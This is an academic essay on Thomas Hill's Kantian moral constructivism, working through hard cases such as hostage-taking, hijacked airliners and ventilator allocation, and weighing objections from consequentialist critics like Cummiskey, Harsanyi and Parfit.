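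*Moral Construction as a Task* clarifies why Hill chooses legislators with moral motives. He acknowledges that doing without such motives has theoretical advantages. If self-interested parties choose a rule that protects the weak, nobody can object that the rule merely repeats the parties' own concern for the weak. Hill gives up this advantage to follow Kant. But his legislators can give the packer a reason that is about him, namely that the jokes treat him as worthless, whereas Rawls's parties would protect him only because they might be in his place.

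The utilitarian's ban depends on the total of benefits and harms, so the crew's laughter counts against it, and would count for more if the crew were larger. Hill's legislators also care about consequences. For example, he thinks they would need to know about family relationships and child development to see why they should forbid incest between consenting adults. But they do not assess rules only by the good the rules produce. In the Kansas lecture, Hill adds that our acts do not just affect the future but also "treat people, well or badly, now". On this view, something is wrong with the foreman's performance even if the packer never finds out.

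### Dignity as the result of the rules

In Hill's 2020 chapter, the legislators start from the idea that humanity is an end in itself. The mid-level principles they adopt, together with the higher-order requirement to follow them, constitute the status of dignity.

The packer's dignity therefore includes his protection under the ban on mockery. Saying that the foreman violated the packer's dignity sums up the case against the foreman without adding a reason to it.

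Hill also points out where his comparison between dignity and a judge's office fails. A judge can resign her office, but people cannot give up their status as human beings. We might say that a wedding guest who gets drunk and insults everyone has thrown away his dignity, but Hill treats this as only a metaphor, since the guest has behaved in a way unworthy of his status but still has it. The protections of dignity also apply everywhere, whereas a judge's powers end at the borders of her jurisdiction. Hill thinks that in this sense dignity raises the status of even the powerful. If everyone respected it, an autocrat would lose privileges that his country's laws now give him, but he would still have a right not to be tortured or murdered, wherever he was.

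A status made up of rules cannot justify those rules. Hill had already seen this in the Tanner Lectures, where he noted that people once said "He is a duke, so treat him accordingly." This would persuade only someone who already agreed about how to treat dukes. If we define a human being as someone with a right to respect, human beings have this right by definition, but we still have to ask who counts as a human being.

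The legislators now start from humanity instead, which raises the question of why humanity matters. In *Moral Construction as a Task*, Hill says that to call humanity a basic value is just to say that we have good reasons to respect it. This is what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls a "buck-passing" view of value, on which value is not a further fact that supplies the reasons. So Hill cannot say that the legislators should care about the packer because he has a special property of worth. He has to rely on his claim that people who take duty seriously are already committed to respecting humanity.

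### The charge of circularity

A critic may object that Hill builds respect for persons into the legislators and then presents it as their conclusion. Hill accepts that his starting points are moral. He says the metaphor of "constructing" principles would mislead us if it suggested children building without a plan from a pile of assorted materials. He compares his approach to that of John Locke, who assumed certain moral laws of nature and argued from them to principles of government, whereas Thomas Hobbes tried to reach such principles from prudence alone.

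An argument like Locke's is not circular if its premises are more general than its conclusions and have some support of their own. For example, under a constitution that protects free speech, a city council still has to work out whether protesters may use loudspeakers outside a hospital at night.

Hill also tries to define "rational" without assuming moral conclusions. In a note to the Kansas lecture, he says that the procedure would be circular if a rational person were one who responds to all good reasons, including moral ones. There he treats the wish not to be mocked or manipulated as a preference that rational people have independently of their particular projects, and denies that it enters the procedure as a moral conviction. But in *Moral Construction as a Task*, from the same year, he says that basic moral values partly motivate the legislators. He could reconcile these claims by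 saying that the legislators' commitment to humanity gives them a reason to protect everyone, while the preferences of rational people indicate what to protect them from.

Even so, the charge has some force in the warehouse case. If Hill's premises already include the claim that no rational person wants others to mock him as worthless, it is not very surprising that the legislators forbid mockery, and someone who doubted the premise would not learn much from the derivation. The procedure contributes more when the legislators' values conflict, as they do over a cartoon that ridicules a religious leader. The legislators value both freedom to criticize and protection from contempt, and the premises do not settle which should prevail. But the legislators are also less likely to agree about such cases, and the result becomes harder to predict the more it depends on their deliberation rather than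 on what Hill has already assumed.

The American philosopher Richard Dean draws a distinction that could help. In *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity* (2021), he allows that respect among idealized persons, such as deliberators who arrive at moral rules, may be a foundation of moral theory. He distinguishes this from respect for a capacity that all actual persons have, and lists Hill among the philosophers who base moral duties on respect of this second kind. Hill could adopt the distinction by having the legislators first respect one another as deliberators, then deriving our duties to actual people from the rules they make. The argument in the Tanner Lectures has this structure. But the legislators of 2020 start with more than respect for each other's arguments, because they already regard humanity in every person as an end in itself.

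### When conscientious people disagree

Kant could expect his legislators to agree, because in the kingdom of ends he sets aside the differences that might divide them. But actual people who try to think as legislators will often reach different conclusions. For example, two newspaper editors may both think honestly about whether the ban on mockery rules out the cartoon of the religious leader and still disagree.

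Hill returns to this problem in *Kantian Ethics and Utopian Thinking*, but his detailed answer is in the Tanner Lectures. There he applies the procedure to its own limitations by asking what ideal legislators would recommend to people who cannot agree. They would tell us to keep looking for agreement by bringing more people into the discussion, learning about other cultures and, where argument fails, accepting mediation. If we still disagree, each of us should admit that she may be wrong, then act on the principles she honestly thinks are the best candidates for being justifiable to everyone. Hill calls the point on which all reasonable deliberation would converge "moral truth", but he does not think we often know what it is. He adds in a note that there may sometimes be no fact of the matter about which of several candidates is best.

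Hill's answer changes what we can expect from the procedure. Someone who says that the legislators would adopt a certain rule is giving her own considered judgement, and an equally careful person may disagree. The standard still rules out a good deal. For example, the foreman cannot claim to have acted conscientiously if he never considered how his performance looked to the packer. But the standard does not show which of the two editors is right. Tönissen (2023), reviewing Hill's late essay collection *Beyond Duty*, reports that Hill also leaves it to judgement exactly when to make an exception to a general rule, and accepts that reasonable people may disagree about it.

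Individual conscience may be enough for many private decisions, but it is less satisfactory for shared rules. Hill favours such rules partly because they coordinate what people do and assure them that others will comply, and they cannot do this if everyone acts on a different set. Gerald Gaus addresses this problem in his chapter of *Reason, Value, and Respect*, the volume in Hill's honour. On his account, a person first decides by conscience, as if they were a lone Kantian legislator, and then reconsiders that decision in light of the needs and benefits of a public authority.

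A flood rescue service would have good reason to want its pilots to take Gaus's second step. If one pilot always flies to the larger group and another tosses a coin, stranded people do not know what to expect, and two crews may fly to the same house. A pilot who believes the legislators would have chosen the coin toss could still follow a common policy of flying to the larger group, while continuing to argue for the coin toss between emergencies.

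## How the legislators make exceptions

Rescue pilots can follow a common policy on whom to help first without doing anything that is normally wrong. Hill also had to explain when someone may kill, lie or coerce. If the legislators allowed these acts whenever the gains outweighed the losses, they would be using the global maximizing strategy that he rejects. But under an absolute ban, the police would not be allowed to shoot a man who was firing into a crowd.

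### Three kinds of rule

In his chapter in Kato and Schönrich, Hill divides mid-level principles into absolute, presumptive and derivative ones. Absolute principles hold without exception, even in a world with as much wrongdoing as ours. His examples are the bans on genocide, murder, slavery, torture and rape. If someone suspects that every rule has exceptions, Hill suggests writing the motive into the rule, since it is hard to think of circumstances that would justify murder for profit or torture for amusement.

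Under presumptive principles, we should not deceive, coerce or manipulate people, or deprive them of life, liberty, or the resources and self-respect they need to live as rational autonomous persons. Hill calls these "inherent presumptions" of human dignity because anyone can see directly how breaking them conflicts with the value of humanity. Nobody would need an exception in a perfect world, where everyone would follow them, but Hill says with regret that in our world it may sometimes be right to act against them.

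Derivative principles, such as the ban on incest, also depend on facts about human psychology or particular kinds of situation. Hill notes that "sexual intercourse between siblings" does not show what is wrong with the act, whereas a description of murder does. He compares "putting arsenic in someone's coffee" with "taking someone's life". Both are obviously wrong to anyone who knows what arsenic does, but only the second description includes the reason.

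A derivative rule can be absolute. Hill thinks, for example, that the legislators might ban incest without exception. "Derivative" describes how they justify a rule, while "absolute" and "presumptive" describe whether it has exceptions.

The absolute rules are harder to apply than they seem. In the same chapter, Hill describes murder as "the intentional taking of a human life." He must mean something narrower, because otherwise a police marksman who shot a gunman dead would be a murderer, and Hill's own example of a justified bombing would break an absolute ban. If he means wrongful killing, the ban has no exceptions, but we still have to work out which killings are wrongful. If he means deliberately killing someone who threatens nobody, the ban is more specific and forbids killing one innocent person to save five. Hill does not say which he means.

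Torture raises a similar difficulty. According to Tönissen, Hill's essays in *Beyond Duty* allow torturing a terrorist to defuse a bomb, which conflicts with the list of absolute bans. Specifying the motive in the ban does not resolve the conflict, because a ban on torture for amusement does not cover an interrogator who wants to find a bomb. Hill introduces the list with "arguably", so it is probably safer to read it as his judgement about which rules the legislators would keep than as a fixed boundary.

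### Exceptions that share the rule's reason

Hill gives three main examples of justified exceptions to presumptive rules. In the first, terrorists are massacring innocent people with chemical weapons. A carefully targeted bombing would stop them but might also kill bystanders. Hill says there should be a strong presumption against the bombing, because it goes directly against what legislators who value humanity would want. But in extreme circumstances, the concern that supports the ban on killing may also justify an exception.

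The second example is Kant's case of a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Kant notoriously said that you may not lie to him. Hill thinks the legislators could allow this lie while still treating serious lies in general as presumptively wrong.

The third case is a wartime spy working against an evil regime. To keep her cover, she has to join its agents in shouting racial slurs at a victim. She will soon be able to pass on information that will lead to the rescue of this victim and others. Hill thinks an exception arguably makes sense here. He bases it on the same concern for humanity that justifies the ban on mockery, not on a "utilitarian calculation".

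Suppose that the bombing, instead of stopping a massacre, would end a blockade that had made petrol slightly more expensive for fifty million drivers. Hill's condition excludes their savings from the start, however large the total, because the ban on killing does not exist to keep petrol cheap.

The condition is less helpful when lives are at stake on both sides. Concern for humanity supports the ban on killing bystanders, but it also supports rescuing the people the terrorists are gassing. A critic could say that Hill is then letting the consequences decide and calling it concern for humanity. He needs a further way to tell which exceptions this concern supports.

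The spy case suggests one way to justify an exception. The victim of the slurs is among the people the spy will rescue, so she could explain to him afterwards why she joined in, and he would have a reason of his own to accept the explanation. If her information could save only prisoners in another city, the slurs would be much harder to justify to him.

Hill insists that breaking a presumptive rule is always regrettable in some respect, even when we must do it. He describes as tragic the cases of would-be pacifists who have to kill in a just war, and of a slave who wants to resist a brutal foreman but has to stay silent for his family's sake. If the slave resists anyway, with some faint hope of success, Hill thinks the resistance would be wrong, all things considered, but might come from a more admirable motive than the choices of someone who always calculates the odds. The presumption therefore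 still matters after the decision, so the spy, for example, would have good reason to seek out the victim after the war and apologize.

### How a Kantian might respond to terrorists

Hill (1991), in *Making exceptions without abandoning the principle*, asks what we may do when terrorists threaten the lives of innocent hostages. He assumes without argument that the terrorists are in the wrong. He separates the moral task of determining which responses are permissible from the instrumental task of finding which of those best reduces terrorist violence.

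Hill discusses only the moral task, and warns that even this is too large to complete in an essay. A full answer would require settling deep questions of moral theory, establishing the relevant facts, distinguishing many kinds of case and comparing our judgements about similar problems.

Hill begins with the humanity formula, which he also calls the "dignity principle", and argues that a Kantian can accept legitimate exceptions to rules against killing. He takes the cases in order of difficulty, starting with a gunman who is about to shoot a hostage. The gunman keeps his dignity, but Hill says in the late chapter that a person may forfeit some of the specific rights derived from it. On this view, a marksman may shoot the gunman to stop him without treating him as worthless. If the gunman drops his weapon, that reason for shooting him no longer applies. He still has a claim not to be treated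 with contempt, and the police owe him medical care if they have wounded him.

Other responses endanger innocent people. Suppose the police can reach the hostages only by blowing a hole in a wall, and the blast might kill someone on the other side. Hill thinks the hard questions begin here, because the hostages have done nothing to forfeit their protection. His later bombing example shows what an exception would require. The terrorists are already killing people, the bombers aim carefully at them, and the circumstances are extreme. Hill also imagines that everyone except the terrorists, "assessing their risks", would find it reasonable to endorse the bombing. He thinks even the terrorists would arguably have to agree if they could set aside their ideology and reason as legislators. By the same standard, the police should not blast the wall if they could end the siege safely by waiting another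 hour.

The hardest cases are those in which someone considers deliberately sacrificing an innocent person. Suppose the terrorists will release five hostages if the authorities kill a journalist who has exposed them. Unlike the deaths of the people behind the wall, hers would be the means of saving the others, so the plan would fail if she escaped. Hill approaches such cases through the legislators, but none of the exceptions in his 2020 chapter involves deliberately killing an innocent person. On the informative reading of "murder", his absolute ban would forbid killing the journalist.

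The American philosopher Samuel Kerstein doubts that Hill's legislators would reach this result. Kerstein, in his review of *Virtue, Rules, and Justice*, Hill's 2012 essay collection, sets out six prescriptions that guide their deliberations:

1. Treat people only in ways that we could justify to them and to all other rational persons who take a suitably impartial view.
2. Do not weigh the dignity of some persons against the dignity of others.
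3. Treat persons as having rights that limit what we may do to them, even for good ends.
4. Value the existence of each person, with a strong presumption against killing and in favour of helping people to live.
5. Express respect for persons simply as persons.
6. Count other people's personal ends as worthy of attention and aid.

Hill says that all of these except the first are presumptions, which we may override in tragic cases. Kerstein tests this on a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save five comrades. If the second prescription forbids comparing their lives with his, the legislators might have to forbid his sacrifice, although most people think it heroic. Hill could answer that the duty to help people live prevails here. But Kerstein asks why, if that duty can override the ban on such comparisons, it could not also justify killing an innocent person to save five. Appealing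 to that person's rights would not help, because the legislators have yet to decide what those rights are.

Part of the answer is that the soldier chooses to die and the journalist does not, so a rule permitting volunteers does not have to justify killing anyone against his will. But this only explains why the legislators could treat the two cases differently, and Kerstein asks whether they must. That leaves the first prescription, which Hill does not list among the presumptions that tragic cases can override. It requires anyone who proposes killing the journalist to be able to justify it to her.

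### A hundred hostages

Hill's remark about people "assessing their risks" suggests how someone might try to justify an exception. In a hypothetical case, gunmen are holding 100 people in a hotel and plan to shoot five of them, whom they will choose by lot. They will spare the five if the authorities kill one of the other 95, also chosen by lot. Everyone knows that the gunmen would keep their word and that giving in would not encourage further attacks.

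If the authorities refuse, each person has a 5 in 100 chance of dying. If they comply, a person dies only if the gunmen do not draw her name and the authorities do, which has a chance of 95/100 × 1/95, or 1 in 100. So before the first draw, everyone has a selfish reason to want the authorities to comply, because it would cut each person's risk from 5% to 1%. A legislator could propose the rule without asking anyone to accept a greater risk for the sake of the others.

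Once the gunmen have drawn five names, the rule would take those five from certain death to safety, but it would give each of the other 95, who were safe, a slightly more than 1% chance of dying. The argument therefore depends on judging the rule before anyone knows whose name will be drawn. Hill's legislators do choose general rules in advance, and they may not argue from their own position, which supports judging the rule at that earlier point. Still, the woman whom the authorities select could object that she was in no danger until they came for her.

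Now suppose that ten of the 100 people are hotel staff, whom the gunmen would never harm. The five victims will come from the 90 guests, and the gunmen will spare them only if the authorities kill one of the staff.

| | Risk of death if the authorities refuse | Risk of death if they comply |
|---|---|---|
| Same draw for all: each of the 100 | 5% | 1% |
| Staff singled out: each of the 90 guests | 5.6% | 0% |
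| Staff singled out: each of the 10 staff | 0% | 10% |

The total deaths and average risk are the same in both versions: complying means one death instead of five, and the average risk across the 100 people falls from 5% to 1%. But the staff have no reason of their own to accept the rule, because they would go from complete safety to a one in ten chance that the authorities will kill them, and would gain nothing.

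One could revive the argument by supposing that a legislator does not know whether she is a guest or a cleaner, and thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 100 people. She would again calculate that the rule cuts her risk from 5% to 1%. Hill asks legislators to set aside personal differences, but he does not ask them to forget which people a rule would harm. They have to be able to justify the rule to those people, and telling a cleaner that she might have been a guest is a weak justification.

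The argument would also be stronger if the staff in one siege were as likely as anyone else to be the endangered guests in the next. It fails because the same people always bear the risk and never share the benefit.

Only part of this reasoning is Hill's. He imagines people endorsing a dangerous policy after considering their own risks, and he requires that we can justify our rules to everyone. But he gives no figures and describes no lottery, and his example is a bombing that might kill bystanders. Applying the reasoning to authorities who pick out an innocent person and kill her goes further than he does, and his ban on murder may well forbid it.

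There is also a separate reason to hesitate. Suppose that in every 100 people, five will die of organ failure unless surgeons kill one healthy person, chosen by lot, and transplant the organs. The percentages are the same, but very few people would want to live under this rule. The legislators could reply that people want more than the best chance of staying alive. They also want others not to treat their bodies as spare parts, and Hill expects the legislators to protect this, among other things. So even if a policy reduces everyone's risk, the legislators would still need to ask what it permits people to do to one another.

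### The passengers on a hijacked plane

In February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law of this kind, a provision of the Aviation Security Act. It allowed a federal minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers were going to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The Court's objection based on dignity concerned the innocent people on board, and did not apply to a plane carrying only the attackers.

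Bertram (2011), in *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein's discussion of the judgment. The Court considered the argument that the passengers would agree to being shot down if anyone could ask them, since they were almost certain to die anyway. It rejected this argument even assuming the minister was right about all the facts. Consenting might be sensible, but that does not mean the passengers have consented.

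The argument from shared risk is stronger in the plane case than in the hotel case. If the passengers are certain to die within minutes, shooting down the plane barely changes their prospects and saves many people on the ground. Anyone might at some time be on such a plane or in an office tower. So if officials never mistook a harmless plane for a dangerous one, a rule allowing the shooting would reduce the risk for some people and raise it for almost nobody.

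Hill could accept the Court's point about consent without accepting its conclusion. When he says that people would endorse a bombing, he means that there are reasons that would justify the policy to all of them, and he does not have to claim that anyone has actually agreed to it. So he could tell the passengers' families that the decision was justifiable to the passengers, but he could not console them by saying that the passengers chose it.

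Ripstein goes further and argues that the number of people saved cannot matter. If the state may not order someone to stand in the path of a bullet to save one person, it may not do so to save many, even if the person it orders is likely to die soon anyway. On his reading of Kant, people make laws for the sake of their independence, which they cannot trade for anything. Hill's legislators value staying alive as well as freedom, so they can consider risks to life when choosing rules.

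Bertram thinks the judgment shows that this kind of Kantianism is absurd. Some commenters on his post replied that a Kantian need not agree with the Court, because the air force would not be using the passengers at all. Their presence does nothing to stop the attack, and the pilot would have the same reason to fire if only the hijackers were aboard. This distinguishes the passengers from the journalist, whose death is what the terrorists demand, but the only difference between them and the people behind the hotel wall is that the passengers' deaths are almost certain.

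Another commenter defended the Court on practical grounds. German law can excuse an officer who kills in a desperate situation, but he thought a statute authorizing the killing of innocent people in advance would be dangerous, since officials would abuse such rules and weaken them over time. Hill's legislators could take this seriously, because they make rules for people who do not always follow them. They might refuse to give ministers a standing power to shoot down planes, and still judge that a particular pilot had acted rightly. But nobody could then know beforehand what the air force would do, and Hill wants shared rules partly to make such conduct predictable.

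### Choosing who gets a ventilator

Some losses result from scarcity rather than killing. In *Kantian Dignity and the Allocation of Scarce, Life-Saving Resources*, Kerstein (2024) uses such cases to compare two Kantian accounts of dignity.

He calls the first "Orthodox Kantianism" and cites Hill's 1992 book among its sources. On this account persons have incomparable worth, so no group of persons is worth more or less than any other. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, a girl of 13 who would live for many decades with it and a patient of 60 who would live for a few more years. Kerstein argues that orthodox Kantians could not give it to the girl outright. Doing so to gain more years of life would imply that she is worth more than the older patient, and doing so because the older patient has already had a full life would imply that a person's worth declines with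 age. Presumably they should hold a lottery with equal chances.

Kerstein finds this hard to accept, as he expects most people will. He proposes an alternative with two parts, the first of which has priority:

- Nobody may use another person merely as a means.
- Whenever we treat a person in some way, we must treat them as having unconditional and "preeminent" value, meaning that no amount of anything other than persons could be worth as much.

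This value is preeminent but not incomparable, so it can be right to save twenty people rather than one because twenty have more worth. It can also be right to preserve a person for a longer rather than a shorter time, as we might a painting or a rare species of tree. The hospital may therefore treat the girl straight away, though it may also hold a lottery. But since the first part has priority, the hospital could not use one patient merely as a means to save twenty. Kerstein thus permits some of the calculations of worth that Hill rejects, but limits how people may act on them.

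Kerstein does not think his account gets every case right. In one example, a land speculator named Danny blocked health clinics in a poor neighbourhood, so Cindy's diabetes went untreated, which reduced her life expectancy. Both are now 60 and need the same antiviral treatment, which would give Cindy ten more years and Danny twenty. On Kerstein's account, the hospital may treat Danny straight away, but treating Cindy straight away would fail to respect Danny's dignity. Kerstein accepts that some readers will count this against the account, but adds that such disrespect is not always wrong, all things considered. Hill faces a similar difficulty, because he also holds that wrongdoing does not reduce what we owe a person as a human being.

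Hill need not accept the lottery that Kerstein attributes to the orthodox view. His legislators can ask which rule they could justify to every patient, without asking which patient is worth more. If a rule gives ventilators to the young first, people who live under it from birth have a better chance of reaching 60, in return for a worse chance of living long after that. The rule favours the same people when they are young and disfavours them if they survive to be old, as in the version of the hotel case with one draw for all. It would be harder to justify to people who are already 60 when the hospital adopts it.

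In another of Kerstein's cases, two seven-year-olds, Abby and Bethany, need the same ventilator. Abby can expect to live to 80, but Bethany only to 60, because of an existing illness such as diabetes. Kerstein's account allows the hospital to save Abby straight away. But the argument from shared risk does not support this, at least if Bethany has been ill for as long as she can remember. She will never be the healthier patient, so a rule of always saving the patient who would live longer leaves her in the same position as the hotel staff.

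## Whether the legislators end up maximizing after all

When Hill's legislators ask how a rule for ventilators changes people's chances of staying alive, they sound a little like people who want to save as many lives as they can. Some philosophers think Kant's premises, followed consistently, lead to consequentialism, the family of theories on which acts or rules are right because of how good their results are. Hare, in *Kant and utilitarianism*, argues that Kant "could have been a utilitarian, though he was not", and that his formal theory may even require utilitarianism.

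Hill is more exposed to this charge than Kant was. *Kant and Consequentialism* by Gluchman lists him among the Kantians who tried to make Kant's ethics more practical. Kant would not allow a lie even to a murderer, so he never had to say how much good a lie must do to be permissible. Hill allows that lie, so he has to justify where he draws the line.

### Cummiskey and the priceless statues

Cummiskey made the charge in detail in an article, "Kantian Consequentialism" (1990), and a book of the same title (1996). In *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law*, he argues that Kant's target was a sophisticated kind of egoism, and that Kant's case for a formal moral law gives no good reason to reject consequentialism. Kant's claim that a good will is not good because of what it achieves is about how to judge an agent, and doesn't settle what she should be trying to do. A doctor who sincerely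 tries to save as many patients as possible, and loses them all when the power fails, has as good a will as one who succeeds.

Cummiskey (1996), in *Kantian Consequentialism*, starts from premises that many Kantians would accept:

- Every rational being is an end that gives all rational agents reasons to act.
- Taking this end seriously means helping rational beings to survive and flourish, as well as leaving them alone.
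- Rational beings matter more than happiness, so no amount of pleasure makes up for the loss of one.
- All rational beings matter equally.

Cummiskey concludes that, in exceptional circumstances, we should sacrifice one innocent person to save a larger number. To reject this conclusion, a Kantian would need the further premise that we may not harm one person even to prevent greater harm to others. Cummiskey argues that Kant never justifies this premise.

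Hill would answer that dignity cannot be added up. Cummiskey replies to Hill using Hill's own comparison of a person with a priceless object. Suppose you can save two of three priceless statues only by destroying the third. You cannot claim that the two you save make up for the one you destroy, but if you leave the third alone, you also cannot claim that it makes up for the two you lose. The ban on compensation applies to both choices, so it gives you no reason to prefer doing nothing. Cummiskey thinks you still have good reason to save as many statues as you can, since each is priceless.

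This is a strong reply to anyone who relies only on the claim that persons have no equivalent. In his Kansas lecture, Hill accepts that we often have to make hard choices, and insists only that we may not justify them by saying that two people are worth twice as much as one. Cummiskey could accept that restriction and still hold that we should save the larger number.

However, the comparison leaves out that people are owed an explanation, unlike a statue that a curator smashes. The journalist whose death the terrorists demand can ask why she should be the one to die, and Hill's legislators have to answer her. In the same lecture, Hill says that the status of a human being "constrains what each may do, even to ameliorate the treatment of others." Cummiskey finds this premise missing in Kant. Hill includes it in his legislators' outlook, but that does not prove it. He could appeal to what people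 claim for themselves to support it, but the five hostages claim rescue as sincerely as the journalist claims her life.

Weinstock (2000), in *David Cummiskey, Kantian Consequentialism*, argues against Cummiskey that sacrificing one person to save two makes sense only if it does not matter which people exist, as long as there are as many as possible. But then it should make equal sense to sacrifice one person to bring two new people into existence. Cummiskey avoids this by limiting his concern to people who already exist, a limit Weinstock considers ad hoc. Cummiskey could reply that we cannot wrong people who never exist. That seems right, but it shifts the emphasis from how many rational beings there are to what we owe particular people, which is Hill's starting point.

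Richard Dean replied to Cummiskey in 2000 by questioning his idea of value. Cummiskey assumes that we can first establish that rational beings are valuable and then work out what to choose. Dean argues that for Kant rational choice comes first, because to have value just is to be the object of some kind of rational choice. If so, we have to find out what a rational agent would choose before we know what the value of persons amounts to, and we cannot infer from that value that she would save as many as possible. In *Moral Construction as a Task*, Hill similarly denies that values are entities or facts independent of what rational agents would care about.

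Dean's reply blocks the inference but does not show that rational agents would refuse to maximize. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, grants Korsgaard that moral principles must emerge from correct deliberation, and asks why a consequentialist principle could not. A person who makes a false promise would defeat his own purpose if everyone did the same, but if everyone tried to promote the good, there would be more of it. Kant thought that duties such as the duty not to deceive limit our duty to help. Cummiskey insists that Kantians have to show this rather than assume it, so the dispute depends on what the legislators would choose.

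### Harsanyi's equal chances

The economist John Harsanyi thought he could prove that they would choose the rules with the highest average utility. In papers from the 1950s onwards, he described an impartial judgement as the choice someone would make if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected by it. He also assumed that a rational person facing a risk chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. When every position is equally likely, a rule's expected utility is the average utility of the people living under it.

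Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla look after a mountain hut through the winter, and someone has to get up several times a night to feed the stove. The scores below represent how well each would fare, counting everything they care about.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Carla does it every night | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.33 |

Someone with an equal chance of being each of the three people would choose the rule that leaves Carla with all the work. Harsanyi's scores already include people's attitudes to risk, so he would not let a cautious person count the worry of turning out to be Carla a second time. Three people live in the hut under either rule, so the rule with the higher average also has the higher total, 19 against 18.

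Hill's legislators would reject Harsanyi's picture of impartiality. They know that Carla is the one who will lose her sleep, and she can object, like the cleaner in the hijacked hotel, that she never had a chance of being anyone else.

Hill also notes that an imagined point of view produces no conclusions until the theorist says what motivates the people in it. Harsanyi's choosers maximize average utility because he has them care only about their own prospects and gives them only one way of being impartial about those prospects. His theorem therefore has little bearing on legislators who care about humanity in each person.

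Harsanyi could answer that he has not ignored Carla's humanity, because if being everyone's servant humiliates her, her score should be lower. With a score of minus 10, the average under the second rule falls to 2.67, and taking turns wins. This answer would satisfy many people, but the result still depends on how many others are asleep. If five people each score 9 and Carla scores minus 10, the average is 5.83, so they should take turns. With a sixth sleeper it rises to 6.29, and Carla should do all the work. For Hill, adding a sixth sleeper cannot justify this change. Carla would have the same objection, and the newcomer could give her only the reason the other five had already given, that he would sleep better.

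The two approaches are closer when the chances are real. If the three had drawn lots in the autumn to decide who would feed the stove, Carla would have had a one in three chance of losing, and she could not complain that she never had a chance to benefit. Hill's legislators might accept such a lottery for tiring work. But they would still ask what the winners may do to the loser, for example whether Carla may leave if she becomes ill, and they would not accept an answer based only on the average.

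### Parfit's argument from what everyone could will

The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion without asking people to forget who they are, which makes his argument harder for Hill to dismiss. The two also agree about a good deal. In his own Tanner Lectures, Parfit (2002) considers a lie that would stop a man called Grey from murdering you. I cannot ask you to consent to the lie without revealing it, but Parfit treats this as a technical problem, like getting consent to life-saving surgery from an unconscious patient. You would consent if you could. If I told you the truth and Grey killed you, you could reasonably complain that I should have lied.

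Parfit gives the full argument in *On What Matters* (2011). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
2. People can rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to choose.
3. If everyone accepted certain principles, things would go best, in the sense that everyone would have most reason to want this outcome from an impartial point of view.
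4. So everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose these principles.
5. Nobody has other reasons, such as the wish to survive, that decisively outweigh the impartial ones.
6. No significantly different principles are such that everyone has sufficient reason to choose them.
7. So everyone ought to follow the principles that would make things go best.

In the flood rescue, suppose the rule that makes things go best is that pilots always fly to the larger group. The woman alone on the northern roof has a strong reason to want a different rule, because she will die under this one. She also has a strong reason to want more people to survive in floods everywhere. Parfit thinks that neither reason is decisive, so she could rationally choose either rule. But the two men on the other roof have no good reason to choose a rule that would save fewer people and leave them to drown. So the rule favouring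 the larger group is the only one that everyone could rationally choose.

Critics mostly dispute Parfit's claim that nobody has a decisive reason to reject the principles that make things go best. A father might have a decisive reason to reject a principle that required him to let his own child drown to save two strangers. Parfit can reply that such a principle would not make things go best, since a world without strong love between parents and children would be worse.

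The more important question for Hill is what the journalist may say against a rule that lets the authorities kill her. She would naturally say that it is wrong to kill an innocent person. Parfit does not allow this reply, because we are using the procedure to find out which acts are wrong. Hill has to accept a similar restriction, or his legislators would have nothing to work out. But without that reply, the journalist's most obvious reason to object is that she will die, and the woman on the roof had the same reason. If it was not decisive for her, it is hard to see why it should be decisive for the journalist.

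Parfit argues that the principles that make things go best would forbid surgeons to kill one patient to give his organs to five others. If surgeons did this, people would be afraid to go to hospital and would stop trusting their doctors. These principles give patients the right protection, but seemingly for the wrong reason, because that protection would depend on how much other people worry.

Hill's legislators can object that Parfit considers too narrow a range of reasons. In *Moral Construction as a Task*, Hill explains that valuing humanity puts demands on our deliberations, choices and intentions, which nobody can meet by having a kind thought and then doing whatever he likes. Officials who would have spared the journalist if the terrorists had asked for money still intend her death when they give the order. In the Kansas lecture, Hill adds that the moral quality of an act often depends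 on the values a person puts into practice by doing it. The legislators can therefore reject a rule because of what people do to one another in following it.

Parfit could include contempt for humanity in his ranking of outcomes, and say that it makes a world in which officials kill journalists worse. But terrorists who shoot five hostages also express that contempt, and a world with five such killings is presumably worse than a world with one. To resist the conclusion that an official should kill one person to prevent the five killings, Hill has to hold that the official should not weigh his own act against them as one killing among others.

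Parfit concluded that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists such as Scanlon, who ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, have been climbing the same mountain on different sides. Murphy replies that we should not think of morality as imaginary legislation at all. Real legislators can judge a law by its effects because they know that most people will obey it. Nobody enforces the rules of imaginary legislators, so Murphy sees no moral relevance in what would happen if everyone accepted them. He directs this objection at rule consequentialism and at Scanlon, but it also applies to Hill wherever his legislators defend a rule by the good that general compliance would do. Not all of Hill's reasons depend on compliance, though. When the foreman imitates the packer's prayers, he treats the packer as worthless whether or not anyone else has accepted a ban on mockery.

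### Portmore's Kantian ranking

Hill's legislators would refuse to count a killing they commit as just one among six. The American philosopher Douglas Portmore thinks consequentialists can refuse too. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, he calls his theory Kantsequentialism. It keeps the consequentialist idea that an act is right when no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, but lets the ranking depend on what each agent ought to prefer. Because I owe persons respect, I ought to rank the outcome in which I don't use someone as a mere means above the one in which I do. For example, I may not murder one person to stop the mafia from murdering five.

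If Hill's theory "collapses" into this one, he has lost very little, since the ranking forbids the murder only because persons are ends in themselves. One commenter on Portmore's post said that the theory only mimics deontology, which limits what we may do even for the sake of good results. Another pointed out that it must also address someone who could avoid committing five murders later by committing one now. The agent would be the same in all six, so Portmore would have to rank outcomes differently at different times, with today's murder counting as worse than next year's.

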